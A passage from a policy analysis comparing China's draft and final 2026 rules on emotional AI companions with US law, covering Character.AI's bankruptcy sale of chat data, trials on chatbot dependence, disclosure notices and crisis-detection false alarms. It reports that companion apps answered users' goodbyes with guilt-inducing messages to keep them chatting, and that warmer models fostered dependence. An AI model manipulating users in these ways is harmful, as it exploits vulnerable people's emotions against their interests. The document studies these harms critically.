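Later in 2026, Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that without a fiduciary duty, a company can try to sell or license its users' intimate conversations. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October and sought to sell or license all or most of its assets, including users' accounts and chat histories.

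A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition opened the bidding for the app and its data at $10 million. Dupré reports that Character.AI tried to conceal the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, but the judge would not approve the opening bid unless the backer was named. Forty-two attorneys general had moved to block the sale because of the risk to children's privacy. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. If that is right, the company kept many young users' conversations after banning them from the service.

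Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia had also tried to attach nine user data conditions to the sale of Character.ai. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page contract form for bidders contained none of them. The court could still add privacy terms when it approves a sale.

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and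 data of under-18s would not be transferred. Both deals still need court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Continuity benefits someone who wants to keep a companion. But the company can keep its promise about minors only if it knows which users are minors, and the data that the buyer receives may include that of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. The buyer will also have the conversations of adults who confided in a character under the previous owner.

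A fiduciary law would need a rule for bankruptcy, when a company has to raise money for its creditors and its users' secrets may be among the few things it can sell. Article 14 of the Chinese draft would partly address this by requiring users' explicit consent before a company gives their conversations to a third party. Its protection in a bankruptcy sale would depend largely on whether the buyer of a whole business counts as a third party.

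### Enforcement by regulators and by lawsuits

Singer and Sheehan were less interested in which measures to copy than in who makes companies carry them out. They noted that the draft and California's law both require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, remind users to take breaks and refer suicidal users for help. They thought this might not be a coincidence, because Chinese AI policy specialists follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful. If so, some of the mechanisms Sofi wanted to import may have come partly from American regulation.

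The two systems differ most when something goes wrong. Suppose a companion app fails to help a suicidal woman. California requires the company to have and publish a protocol, but largely lets it choose the methods. If the protocol fails, she or her family can sue for damages, and a court decides whether the company is liable. Under the Chinese draft, the company must have a takeover procedure from the start, and the CAC can act against it for lacking one even if nobody has been harmed.

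A company that fears damages has a reason to look for something better than a hotline link, and it can change its methods without waiting for a regulator. A detailed rule tells a small company what to do before anyone dies, but it can also encourage a company to do only what the inspector requires, even when its own staff can see that the procedure isn't working.

Singer and Sheehan tentatively suggested that liability may work best for continuing harms to individuals, and prescriptive rules for larger-scale threats. That would seem to leave companion chatbots mainly to the courts. But lawsuits are better suited to suicide than to dependence, the harm that the draft added to Chinese regulation. A grieving parent has an obvious reason to sue and can point to a death. A 35-year-old who has slowly lost touch with friends over two years of nightly chats may not think of himself as injured, and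 would struggle to prove that the app was the cause.

The Character.AI case shows two further limits of lawsuits. Because the case settled on private terms before a trial could test the evidence, other companies learned little about what the law required of them. The bankruptcy illustrates that damages deter a company only while it has money to lose. Still, the suits probably helped bring about the ban on minors, which came well before any comparable Chinese rule was in force.

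American public authorities can also act on their own initiative, so the contrast with China is not simply between regulators and lawsuits. New York's attorney general can seek daily penalties from companion services. Geopolitechs describes a 2025 inquiry in which the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies how they assessed and reduced risks to children. Neither authority supervises companion apps as continuously as the CAC would under the draft.

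Singer and Sheehan concluded that neither model had been tested at scale, and that policymakers should treat them as "parallel experiments". Sofi had made a similar argument about the Chinese experiment, hoping it would show whether interruptions reduce overuse, whether human escalation works for millions of users, and what compliance costs.

The advice to watch both countries is sensible, but calling the comparison an "experiment" overstates what analysts could learn from it. China would introduce all its duties at once, for users who differ from Americans in language, apps and much else. If dependence then fell, it would be hard to tell whether the pop-ups, the consent rule or a change in fashion had caused it. Companies may also withdraw a product instead of redesigning it, leaving no way to test whether reminders work on its users. Just Security reports that China's two largest AI platforms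 shut down their customised personas when the final rules took effect in July. The American rules are unsettled too, because a presidential order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge certain state AI laws.

Comparing New York with California may work better. Only New York requires the timed notice for adults. Adults in both states use the same apps in the same language, so a difference in how long they stay could indicate the notice's effect, unless companies show it to everyone because that is simpler.

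## What research shows about break reminders, AI disclosures and emotional dependence

Comparing New York with California would probably require usage data that only the companies hold. For now, the best evidence comes from randomised trials in which people talk to a chatbot for a few weeks and researchers measure what changes. These trials did not test the draft's pop-ups or human takeovers, so they offer only indirect evidence about most of its duties.

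### A month of daily conversation

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. They also scored higher on emotional dependence, which the questionnaire measured as distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The coefficient on daily time was 0.10 for dependence and 0.03 for loneliness.

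This result is weaker than it looks because participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonely may talk longer for that reason. The conditions the researchers assigned had small, mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics (a coefficient of 0.03 on a four-point scale) but slightly less dependent (−0.06 on a five-point scale). Average loneliness fell a little over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a change of season, caused the fall.

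A much larger French trial did have a comparison group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those who talked to the AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and lower in mood than the comparison group. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the sample was 12,365 adults and that the AI group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, although they enjoyed the conversations. This is good evidence that chatting can do some harm, but the researchers told these people to confide in an AI every day, and many might never have done so otherwise.

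Smaller trials found neither harm nor benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students in which only texting with another student reduced loneliness. A supportive AI "friend" did no more for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

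A month may be too short to see much. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Loneliness may lead people to chatbots, and using them may then make the loneliness worse, according to Hedrih's (2026) summary of the result, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*. Participants chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so other events in their lives could explain part of the pattern.

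On balance, this evidence somewhat supports Article 11's duty to watch for dependence in adults as well as minors. Part of the official case for encouraging these products was that AI companionship relieves loneliness, a claim the evidence does not support.

### Whether design causes attachment

The draft also forbids companies to make dependence a design goal, which assumes that design affects dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers altered the internal activity of one open model, Llama 3.1, along a single dimension to raise or lower its warmth and apparent interest in the user. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday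 for four weeks.

At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people who talked to the friendlier versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap, which averaged 6 points, widened over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The friendlier versions did not measurably improve their emotional or social health.

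Kirk and colleagues call this combination, wanting the AI more while liking it less, a sign that dependency is forming, and they found it in 23.0 percent of participants. The label describes only the direction of two trends over four weeks. A person whose sadness rose only slightly could qualify, so the figure doesn't mean that 23 percent were addicted. The comparison between versions is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional, as they would be on a companion app.

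Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness and fell at the highest setting, which seems to have put people off. The typical commercial model of 2025 scored a little below the peak. An inspector looking for violations of Article 9 might therefore target an overly affectionate AI girlfriend and overlook a pleasant, attentive assistant that people find harder to give up.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit in which five of six major companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as guilt appeals. In an experiment with members of the general public, these messages kept people chatting significantly longer or more often. These findings directly support Article 18, which forbids companionship services from obstructing users who want to leave. The Oxford trial supports Article 9's ban on designing for dependence, but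 also suggests that the ban will be hard to apply.

### Dependence on ordinary assistants

Most social and emotional use of AI may happen outside companion apps. In the survey that Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33 percent of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT accounted for most of that use, and only 5 percent had used a product designed for companionship.

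*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that emotional dependence can begin with a practical request. Someone asking an AI for help with a tense email might complain about the colleague who provoked it and get a sympathetic answer. Pleasantly surprised, they would be more likely to bring their next problem to the AI too. The main evidence is that after 28 days of personal conversations with ChatGPT, people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent, and their preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Among people who could choose any topic, the first fell by 5.4 percent and the second rose by 9.5 percent. Preferences changed little among people who kept to impersonal subjects.

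These figures come from the same 981 people as the OpenAI and MIT trial, so they don't replicate it. They also seem at odds with its main results, because people assigned personal topics moved furthest towards AI as a confidant but scored lower on emotional dependence than people who chose their own topics. Perhaps a person can come to prefer an AI's advice without feeling distress when it is unavailable. If so, a company that measured only distress would miss the change that Shi and colleagues worry about, and one that measured preference would flag many people who are content.

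Reddit posts offer some evidence about heavier users. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 interactions from 248,830 posts in seven communities about AI companions, sorted them by the role the AI played and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. In interactions with AI romantic partners, the most common signs were using the chatbot to manage one's mood (38 percent) and strong attachment (15 percent). Disruption of daily life or offline relationships was more frequent with AI "coaches" (25 percent) and "guardians" (19 percent).

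That is surprising, since most public worry is about AI boyfriends and girlfriends. However, the researchers inferred the signs from what people wrote and didn't diagnose anyone. About 62 percent of the posts came from a single Replika forum, and the researchers took only popular posts from the large Character.AI forum, which probably favours dramatic stories. The percentages describe what people post about and can't be read as rates among users. Still, if a chatbot acting as a coach can disrupt someone's life as much as one acting as a lover, a chatbot's role is a poor guide to its risk.

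The research on routine use therefore supports applying the draft's dependence duties to general assistants. That would mean reading "emotional interaction" broadly, which Singer and Sheehan doubted the CAC would do. The research also counts against limiting some protections to "emotional companionship services", as Articles 12 and 18 do. These studies do not examine the cost to the industry.

### The survey of Chinese minors

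All the trials with known locations took place in Western countries. Chinese officials and state media have relied on a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. According to Xinhua, over 60 percent of them had used AI, and more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI.

Xinhua doesn't say whether the second figure refers to everyone in the survey or only to those who had used AI. The first would mean at least 1,700 children, and the second about 1,000, or 12 percent of the sample. Xinhua doesn't give the question either. Far more children would probably agree that they have sometimes felt like this, for example after a quarrel with their parents, than that they feel like this in general.

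Even with a clear question, one survey could not show that AI caused the feeling. Many teenagers did not want to talk to anyone before chatbots existed, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison. It also measured only what children said they preferred, and those who would rather talk to an AI may still spend much of their time with friends. The figure is a reason to look more closely at minors, and it gives modest support to the guardian controls in Article 12. It can't support the duties that cover adults, since no adults took part.

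### Time limits

China has previously tried time limits on video games. In November 2019 the government restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, examined seven billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before and after the change, using records from Unity, a company whose software many game developers use. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of accounts that played heavily in a given week was 0.77 percent before the limits and 0.88 percent afterwards. The stricter limits of September 2021 did not reduce heavy play either.

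This study could hardly have shown that the limits worked, although people often cite it as proof that they failed. The limits applied only to minors, and the records don't include players' ages. Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playtime on its games in September 2020. If they made up a similar share of the heavy players in the Unity records, stopping all of them would have lowered the rate of heavy play from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent. Ordinary fluctuations could hide a change that small, and the researchers had decided in advance that only a twofold change in the odds would matter in practice. The data also come mainly from small developers, who may have ignored rules that Tencent obeyed.

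Later studies asked children directly. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 young people with an average age of just under 11. Their reported gaming time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day after the 2021 limits, and 93.6 percent appeared to comply. These results are hard to reconcile, because the rules allowed only an hour on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and holidays, or about 26 minutes a day in an ordinary week. The researchers point out that the children may have included offline games, which would explain some of the difference. Children may also have been reluctant to admit breaking a rule in a questionnaire that reached them through their teachers or parents.

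*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (2024), by the same group, covers 430 young people who had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 limits. When they wanted to play and couldn't, 59 percent watched short videos, 38 percent went out with family or friends, and 36 percent played sports (they could choose more than one answer). Fourteen percent got round the limits by using a relative's identity. So the policy probably reduced gaming, but much of the saved time went to short videos.

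The draft's two-hour reminder is a far weaker measure than any of this, because users can dismiss it. No trial seems to have tested such a reminder on a companion app, so nobody knows how many users would stop or whether they would soon return.

The two-hour threshold may also be too high. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. A two-hour reminder would probably never have appeared during the month in which their preference for confiding in an AI grew. Someone who opens an app thirty times a day for ten minutes each time would probably not see it either, because the draft counts continuous use. The gaming research gives limited support to the enforceable time limits in Article 12's minor mode. The trials weaken the case for Article 17's reminder as a safeguard against dependence, although it may still help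 a few people who lose track of the time at night.

### Telling users that a chatbot is not human

Most people who grow attached to an AI companion knew it was an AI when they chose the app, so a notice telling them this does not correct a mistake. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, made this argument in an opinion paper of February 2026. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites several studies in which users formed strong attachments while fully aware that their companion was software. Some confide in it because a machine will not gossip about them at school or at work, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

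They also think that reminders could hurt. Someone who feels that only their chatbot listens to them may feel more alone when reminded that it isn't human. In the most extreme case, the researchers fear that reminding users that they can't reach their companion in this reality might encourage suicidal thoughts. They mention a young person whose final message before suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

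The evidence that people can become attached to a chatbot despite knowing it is an AI is stronger than the evidence that reminders can cause harm. Participants in the Oxford trial knew that they were talking to an AI, and many became attached anyway. The claim about harm is based on interviews, reasoning and one case, and the two researchers call for more work on when reminders help. An app could easily test the effect by sending the reminder to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' mood and use a month later.

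Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 experimental study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI responses can make people feel heard, but that labelling them as AI weakens the effect. A label might slow the growth of dependence by making the comfort less convincing, or it might take away some of the comfort from a person who has no other source of it.

Users may know that a chatbot is not human and still believe it has feelings. After four weeks with the friendlier versions of Llama, people in the Oxford trial were more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, though most still did not believe it. Telling users "You are talking to an AI" does not address that belief. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found lower well-being among people who disclosed more about themselves in companionship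 chats, and recommended telling users plainly that the chatbot has no feelings and can't replace human care. It is doubtful that this would work. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users* points out that people have attributed emotions to programs they knew were machines since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966.

Vulnerable teenagers may be the least receptive to AI disclosures. *I am here for you* (2025) compared adolescents' responses to descriptions of two chatbots, one with a warm, "relational" style and one with a "transparent" style. The relational chatbot appealed especially to those who were socially and emotionally vulnerable.

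The main problem with Article 16 is timing. Users are probably calm when they see its notices at first use and at login, but the notice triggered by signs of dependence appears just when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would expect a reminder to do most harm. Liu Xiaochun, a law professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, took the opposite view, telling Xinhua that users who confuse the virtual bond with a real one should see the words "This is a machine, not a real person". Liu also wanted them encouraged to spend time with friends and family, which might be the more useful part of the message. The research supports Article 16's routine notices as a matter of honesty, but undermines the case for the notice triggered by dependence, at least until someone has tested it.

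### False alarms in crisis detection

Several of the draft's duties work only if the company can tell how a user is feeling. Chinese companion apps do not appear to have published error rates for their detection of suicidal intent, and figures from related research are a poor substitute. Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for replies in which ChatGPT overlooked a user's distress and failed to suggest contacting another person. They found such replies in about 4 percent of messages with a neutral voice and 3 percent with an engaging one. These percentages include replies to people who were not distressed, so they don't show what share of distressed users ChatGPT missed.

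Even without measured rates, we can work out how accurate a detector would have to be. An app of Xingye's size has 4.6 million monthly users. If one in a thousand explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm in a given month, as assumed earlier, that is 4,600 people. A detector that catches 90 percent of them would identify 4,140 and miss 460. The number of false alerts would depend on how often it wrongly flags one of the remaining 4,595,400 users.

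| Other users wrongly flagged in a month | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,140 | 45,954 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,140 | 4,595 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,140 | 460 | 10% |

If a detector correctly cleared 99 percent of users who are not suicidal, eleven of every twelve alerts would still be false, because suicidal users are so rare that errors among everyone else would far outnumber them. If staff took over the conversation for an hour after every alert, the company would need about 209 eight-hour shifts a day, compared with 19 if the detector made no mistakes.

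The table also understates the problem of false alarms, because it counts one judgement per user per month, while an app has to judge every conversation. If an app wrongly flagged 1 percent of daily chats, and the errors were independent, someone who chatted on 20 days would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm that month. In reality the same people, such as fans of tragic role-play, would trigger false alarms repeatedly. Fewer users would therefore be affected, but they would soon learn to ignore the alarms or leave the app.

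The harm from a mistaken alert depends on what follows it. An unnecessary message with a helpline number takes the user a few seconds to read, but an unnecessary takeover puts a stranger into a private conversation and may lead to a phone call to the user's mother. A company could prevent most mistaken takeovers by having staff check each alert first, but the staff would then be reading the private chats of tens of thousands of people who were never in danger.

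Dependence is also hard to detect. If the 23 percent figure from the Oxford trial is roughly right, dependence is common enough for even a mediocre detector to be useful. A system that caught 90 percent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 percent of other users would be wrong in only about 27 percent of its alerts. But Kirk and colleagues identified the pattern by repeatedly asking people how much they liked the AI and how sad they felt when conversations ended. An app usually has only the chats, which are ambiguous. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in companion chats, quotes a participant who felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. That remark could reasonably be classified as a sign of dependence, loneliness or a passing low mood.

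The arithmetic supports reserving the human takeover for explicit statements, as Article 11 does, and counts against any takeover that starts automatically. For no more than a tenth of alerts to be false, the detector in this example could wrongly flag at most one ordinary user in 10,000 over a month. It would still miss 460 people who had said they wanted to die or hurt themselves.

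## The final rules of April 2026 and how they bear on each reading

On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued the Measures, which cover fewer products than the draft and ask less of companies when a user is in crisis. They forbid AI partners for minors, which the draft would have allowed with a guardian's consent, and contain a longer list of political bans than the draft. State media led with emotional safety. CGTN (2026) opened its report with the ban for minors, and *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) presented the rules as a response to growing risks. The CAC official in CGTN's report gave the aims as healthy development, national security and the public interest, and raised concerns about mental well-being.

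The table compares the clauses that commentators had argued over. It uses the CAC's Chinese text for the draft and, for the Measures, City-Yuwa's Japanese translation and the English one in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that simulate human traits and interact emotionally (Art. 2) | Only "sustained" emotional interaction; customer service, question answering, work, education and research tools without it fall outside (Art. 2) |
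| Consent for training | Separate consent for all interaction data (Art. 15) | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information (Art. 16) |
| Emotion assessment | Assess users' emotions and degree of dependence (Art. 11) | Identify safety risks; respond to extreme emotion and signs of dependence (Arts. 13, 18) |
| Human takeover | When a user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm (Art. 11) | None; "necessary" intervention, such as assistance (Art. 13) |
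| Guardian or emergency contact | Minors and older users must name one (Art. 11) | All users must name one (Art. 12) |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | No virtual relatives or partners; consent for other services under 14 (Art. 14) |
| Two-hour reminder | Prompt to pause (Art. 17) | Prompt to watch the time, every two hours (Art. 18) |
| Older users | No simulated relatives (Art. 13) | Guidance, warnings and help, with no such ban (Art. 15) |
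| Training data | Must fit core socialist values and reflect traditional culture (Art. 10) | Must be lawful and fit core socialist values (Art. 11) |
| Prohibited content | Shorter political list, binding providers and users (Art. 7) | Longer political list, binding providers only (Art. 8) |
| Security assessment | Covers compliance with Arts. 8–20 (Art. 22) | Covers eight listed topics (Art. 23) |
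| Fines | None of its own (Art. 29) | Up to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) |

### Sustained emotional interaction

Singer and Sheehan had doubted in February that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on every chatbot, and the new Article 2 proved them right. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段志超 and three other lawyers at Han Kun (2026) say the word "sustained" determines what the rules cover. In their reading, the rules apply to long-term emotional companionship but not to a single chat with a customer service bot.

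The list of excluded products clarifies the rules' scope less than it seems to, because a work assistant is excluded only if it involves no sustained emotional interaction, and in that case the definition would not have covered it anyway. If a man asks an assistant for help with a spreadsheet and mentions that his mother has just died, one gentle reply is clearly not sustained interaction. But if he comes back every night for a month to talk about her, the interaction is sustained in any ordinary sense, although the product hasn't changed. The Measures don't specify whether "sustained" describes what a product is for or what a particular user does with it. Just Security calls the term "murky" and notes that the rules leave much of the judgement to companies.

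董慧娟 and 汪彬, two intellectual property scholars at Xiamen University, suggest four signs that a service qualifies, though it need not show all of them:

- It keeps up a continuing exchange with the same user.
- It adapts its replies to that user's history.
- It goes beyond the task into comfort or companionship.
- Its main purpose is something like a relationship, not a task.

They would also limit the definition to services whose main function or feature is an emotional relationship. The spreadsheet assistant would be exempt no matter how long the man talked to it. The rule would be much clearer for companies, but it would not cover the general assistants that account for most companionship use in the Oxford researchers' British survey.

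The CAC also deleted the draft's definition of a provider. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 point out that one company may train a model and another may build a companion on it, and the Measures don't divide the duties between them. The training data rules in Article 11 seem to suit the company that trains the model, while the crisis duties seem to suit the one that builds the companion. Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover services offered from abroad. 贾 and 龙 thought the draft could cover them. Latham & Watkins think the Measures probably don't, although the draft and the Measures refer in nearly the same words to services for the public in China.

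### AI partners and relatives for minors

The draft would have allowed a 16-year-old to have an AI girlfriend with a parent's consent. Article 14 of the final Measures forbids companies to offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, even if a parent consents. Geopolitechs calls this arguably the sharpest red line in the document.

董慧娟 and 汪彬 cite a Chinese case that may help to explain it. According to the state media reports they rely on, an AI chat app had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. They name the app as Zhumengdao, whose operator the Shanghai authorities summoned in June 2025. Their account is more specific than the anonymous case that the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers mentioned during the consultation, though one case is little evidence of how common such harm is.

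The ban's scope is unclear. A character who plays a boy's girlfriend or aunt is plainly forbidden, but one who plays his best friend may not be. Much depends on how broadly officials read "intimate", the Chinese word for which can also mean "close". Article 6 encourages companies to develop AI for the care of young children, so a talking bear that comforts a five-year-old would probably be welcome, unless it claimed to be her mother.

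Defining the ban by the character's role makes it fairly easy to check, but the role may not match the risk very well. In the Reddit posts that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, disruption of daily life was more common with AI "coaches" and "guardians" than with romantic partners. A 13-year-old who tells an AI tutor every night how much he hates school could become just as dependent on it. Article 8 prohibits content that might provoke extreme emotions or bad habits in minors, and minor mode would still apply to him if the tutor counted as a sustained emotional service. But both protections depend on the company knowing his age, and Just Security notes that minors can register with an adult's ID or phone number.

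In other respects, the Measures give teenagers more freedom than the draft did. Companies need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services only if the user is under 14, the same age as in the Personal Information Protection Law. The Measures also drop guardians' power to have a minor's chat history deleted. Article 16 lets the user decide instead, and adds a right to copy the data.

### Consent for training

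Singer and Sheehan called the consent clause "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely", and the CAC did soften it. Article 16 requires separate consent only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. The Personal Information Protection Law already requires this, so the clause largely repeats existing law. Companies can apparently keep using data from other conversations unless users opt out.

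The clause could still matter to companion apps because people tell them so many sensitive things. The law's definition of sensitive information covers health, religion and finances, anything else that could easily harm a person's dignity or safety if it leaked, and all personal information about children under 14. A company that wants to train on its chats must either reliably separate sensitive messages, such as "I can't sleep since the diagnosis", from others, such as "my boss is an idiot", or ask users for consent to train on all of them.

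Commentators often described this clause inaccurately. 段志超 and colleagues told clients that training on interaction data requires separate consent and that the industry's opt-out practice may have to change, but they didn't mention that the clause covers only sensitive information. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, written for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), mentioned this limit but described the clause as a prohibition, without the exception for consent. Latham & Watkins included both the limit and the exception. Geopolitechs left the change out of its list of six main differences from the draft, although it probably mattered more to AI developers than most of those listed.

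### From the human takeover to the emergency contact

The final rules drop the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation. When a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, Article 13 requires "necessary" intervention, such as providing help, and leaves the method to the company, which may still use human operators. The change answers Jeremy Daum's objection to bringing a stranger into the conversation and spares companies the cost of staffing takeovers.

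The final rules widen the duty to contact somebody outside the conversation. Article 12 requires companies to collect information such as a guardian or emergency contact from all users. If a 30-year-old user is suicidal, the company should now have someone to contact, and Article 13 requires it to do so promptly. 段志超 and colleagues say companies should make contact "when necessary", but Article 13 has no such qualification.

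Article 13 also applies when a user faces or has suffered a major property loss. The drafters were presumably thinking of fraud. But suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she has lost the family's savings to a scammer and hasn't dared to tell her husband. If he is her emergency contact, the company has to get in touch with him, and she might have been better off with the stranger the draft provided for.

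False alarms would now reach families as well. In the earlier example, a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand would produce nearly 4,600 mistaken messages or calls a month. The Measures don't require a person to check the alert first.

The CAC removed the ban on simulating older users' relatives, so a widow may talk to an AI version of her late husband. Geopolitechs saw this as pragmatism. The CAC may also have moved part of the issue to its separate draft rules on "digital humans", published a week earlier. According to 段志超 and colleagues, these would regulate the use of a dead person's likeness and require consent for modelling people on their sensitive personal information. Such rules would protect the person being imitated, but do much less for a widow who stops seeing her friends because she prefers the imitation.

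### Whether the political clauses grew

Article 8 of the Measures forbids content that incites subversion of state power, the overthrow of the socialist system or separatism. It also bans promoting terrorism, extremism or "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own, and anything contrary to the core socialist values. The draft's list of bans contained none of these phrases. Both texts mention core socialist values twice, but the draft's Article 6 mentioned them when encouraging new uses of the technology, while Article 8 of the Measures uses them to restrict what a companion may say.

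Most of the additions repeat the 2023 rules on generative AI, which already applied to companion apps, so the practical change is probably small. The ban on historical nihilism is an exception, since the 2023 list does not name it. It could affect companion apps in particular because their users act out stories. If an app produced a wartime romance whose hero is a Nationalist officer who mocks Communist martyrs, the company that runs it might now be in violation. The user would not be, because the final bans cover only providing a service, while the draft's also covered using one.

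The clause on training data changed little. Jeffrey Ding had expected the CAC to weaken it, and the CAC did drop the requirements that datasets reflect traditional Chinese culture and that their sources be traceable. But it kept the core socialist values, the part of the clause that matters most to the political reading, so Ding was only partly right.

The Measures removed much of the text that supported the surveillance objection. The draft required companies to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, while the Measures require them only to identify safety risks and respond to them. Companies still can't notice dependence without some monitoring. The draft also required a company that found a "major safety hazard" in a user to report it to the authorities. Article 24 of the Measures covers hazards in the service itself and drops the duty to report. The man who tells his AI companion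 that he is furious enough to go to Beijing and protest should get a calming message, but the Measures do not require the company to report him to the government.

Officials could still obtain his conversations, because the final rules keep the draft's provisions on network logs, inspections and legally required data sharing. The company will also hold an emergency contact for him, which the draft would have required only for elderly users. These powers are still a reason for caution, but the CAC removed the provision that came closest to making a companion chatbot report its users to the authorities.

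As for marriage and the birth rate, the Measures mention neither, and adults may keep their AI partners.

### Whether the emotional duties survived

Most of the draft's emotional and behavioural duties survived, though often in a milder form. Counted in the same way as the draft, the Measures contain 39 duties, of which 14 are emotional or behavioural, compared with 16 of the draft's 40, and these are still the largest group. The number of content duties fell from five to three, but only because the drafters merged three bans into one much longer one, so the drop is weak evidence that political control was loosened.

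The most important addition is the fifth item of Article 8, which prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming their real relationships. The draft had mainly forbidden companies to make dependence a design goal, which would have been hard to prove, while the new ban covers what the service does. In the University of Cologne blog post *Love, Simulated*, Roeingh (2026) points out that the ban applies to a pattern of behaviour, excessive validation, rather than to particular harmful content.

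How far the ban reaches depends on whether it requires two harms or only one. In City-Yuwa's translation, catering to a user is a violation only if it both induces dependence and damages the user's relationships. Just Security puts an "or" before the damage to relationships, so either result is enough. Under City-Yuwa's reading, a regulator would have to show that the user had relationships to lose. Someone who was already completely isolated when he downloaded the app would then have the least protection, though he may be the person most at risk.

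The final rules strengthened the right to leave. The draft had required an easy exit only from "emotional companionship services", but Article 19 applies to every service under the rules and forbids companies to hold users back by continuing the interaction. The drafters seem to have had in mind chatbot messages such as "Please don't go yet".

The final rules made the two-hour reminder stricter in one way and weaker in another. Companies must now repeat it every two hours, according to City-Yuwa and Latham & Watkins, but it tells users to watch the time instead of asking them to pause. Companies may deliver it within the dialogue, so an AI boyfriend could say tenderly that it is getting late, which might not get users to stop. Latham & Watkins list the reminder among the duties owed to users who show signs of dependence, but the article in the rules does not limit it to those users, and Just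 Security and Roeingh both read it as applying to everyone.

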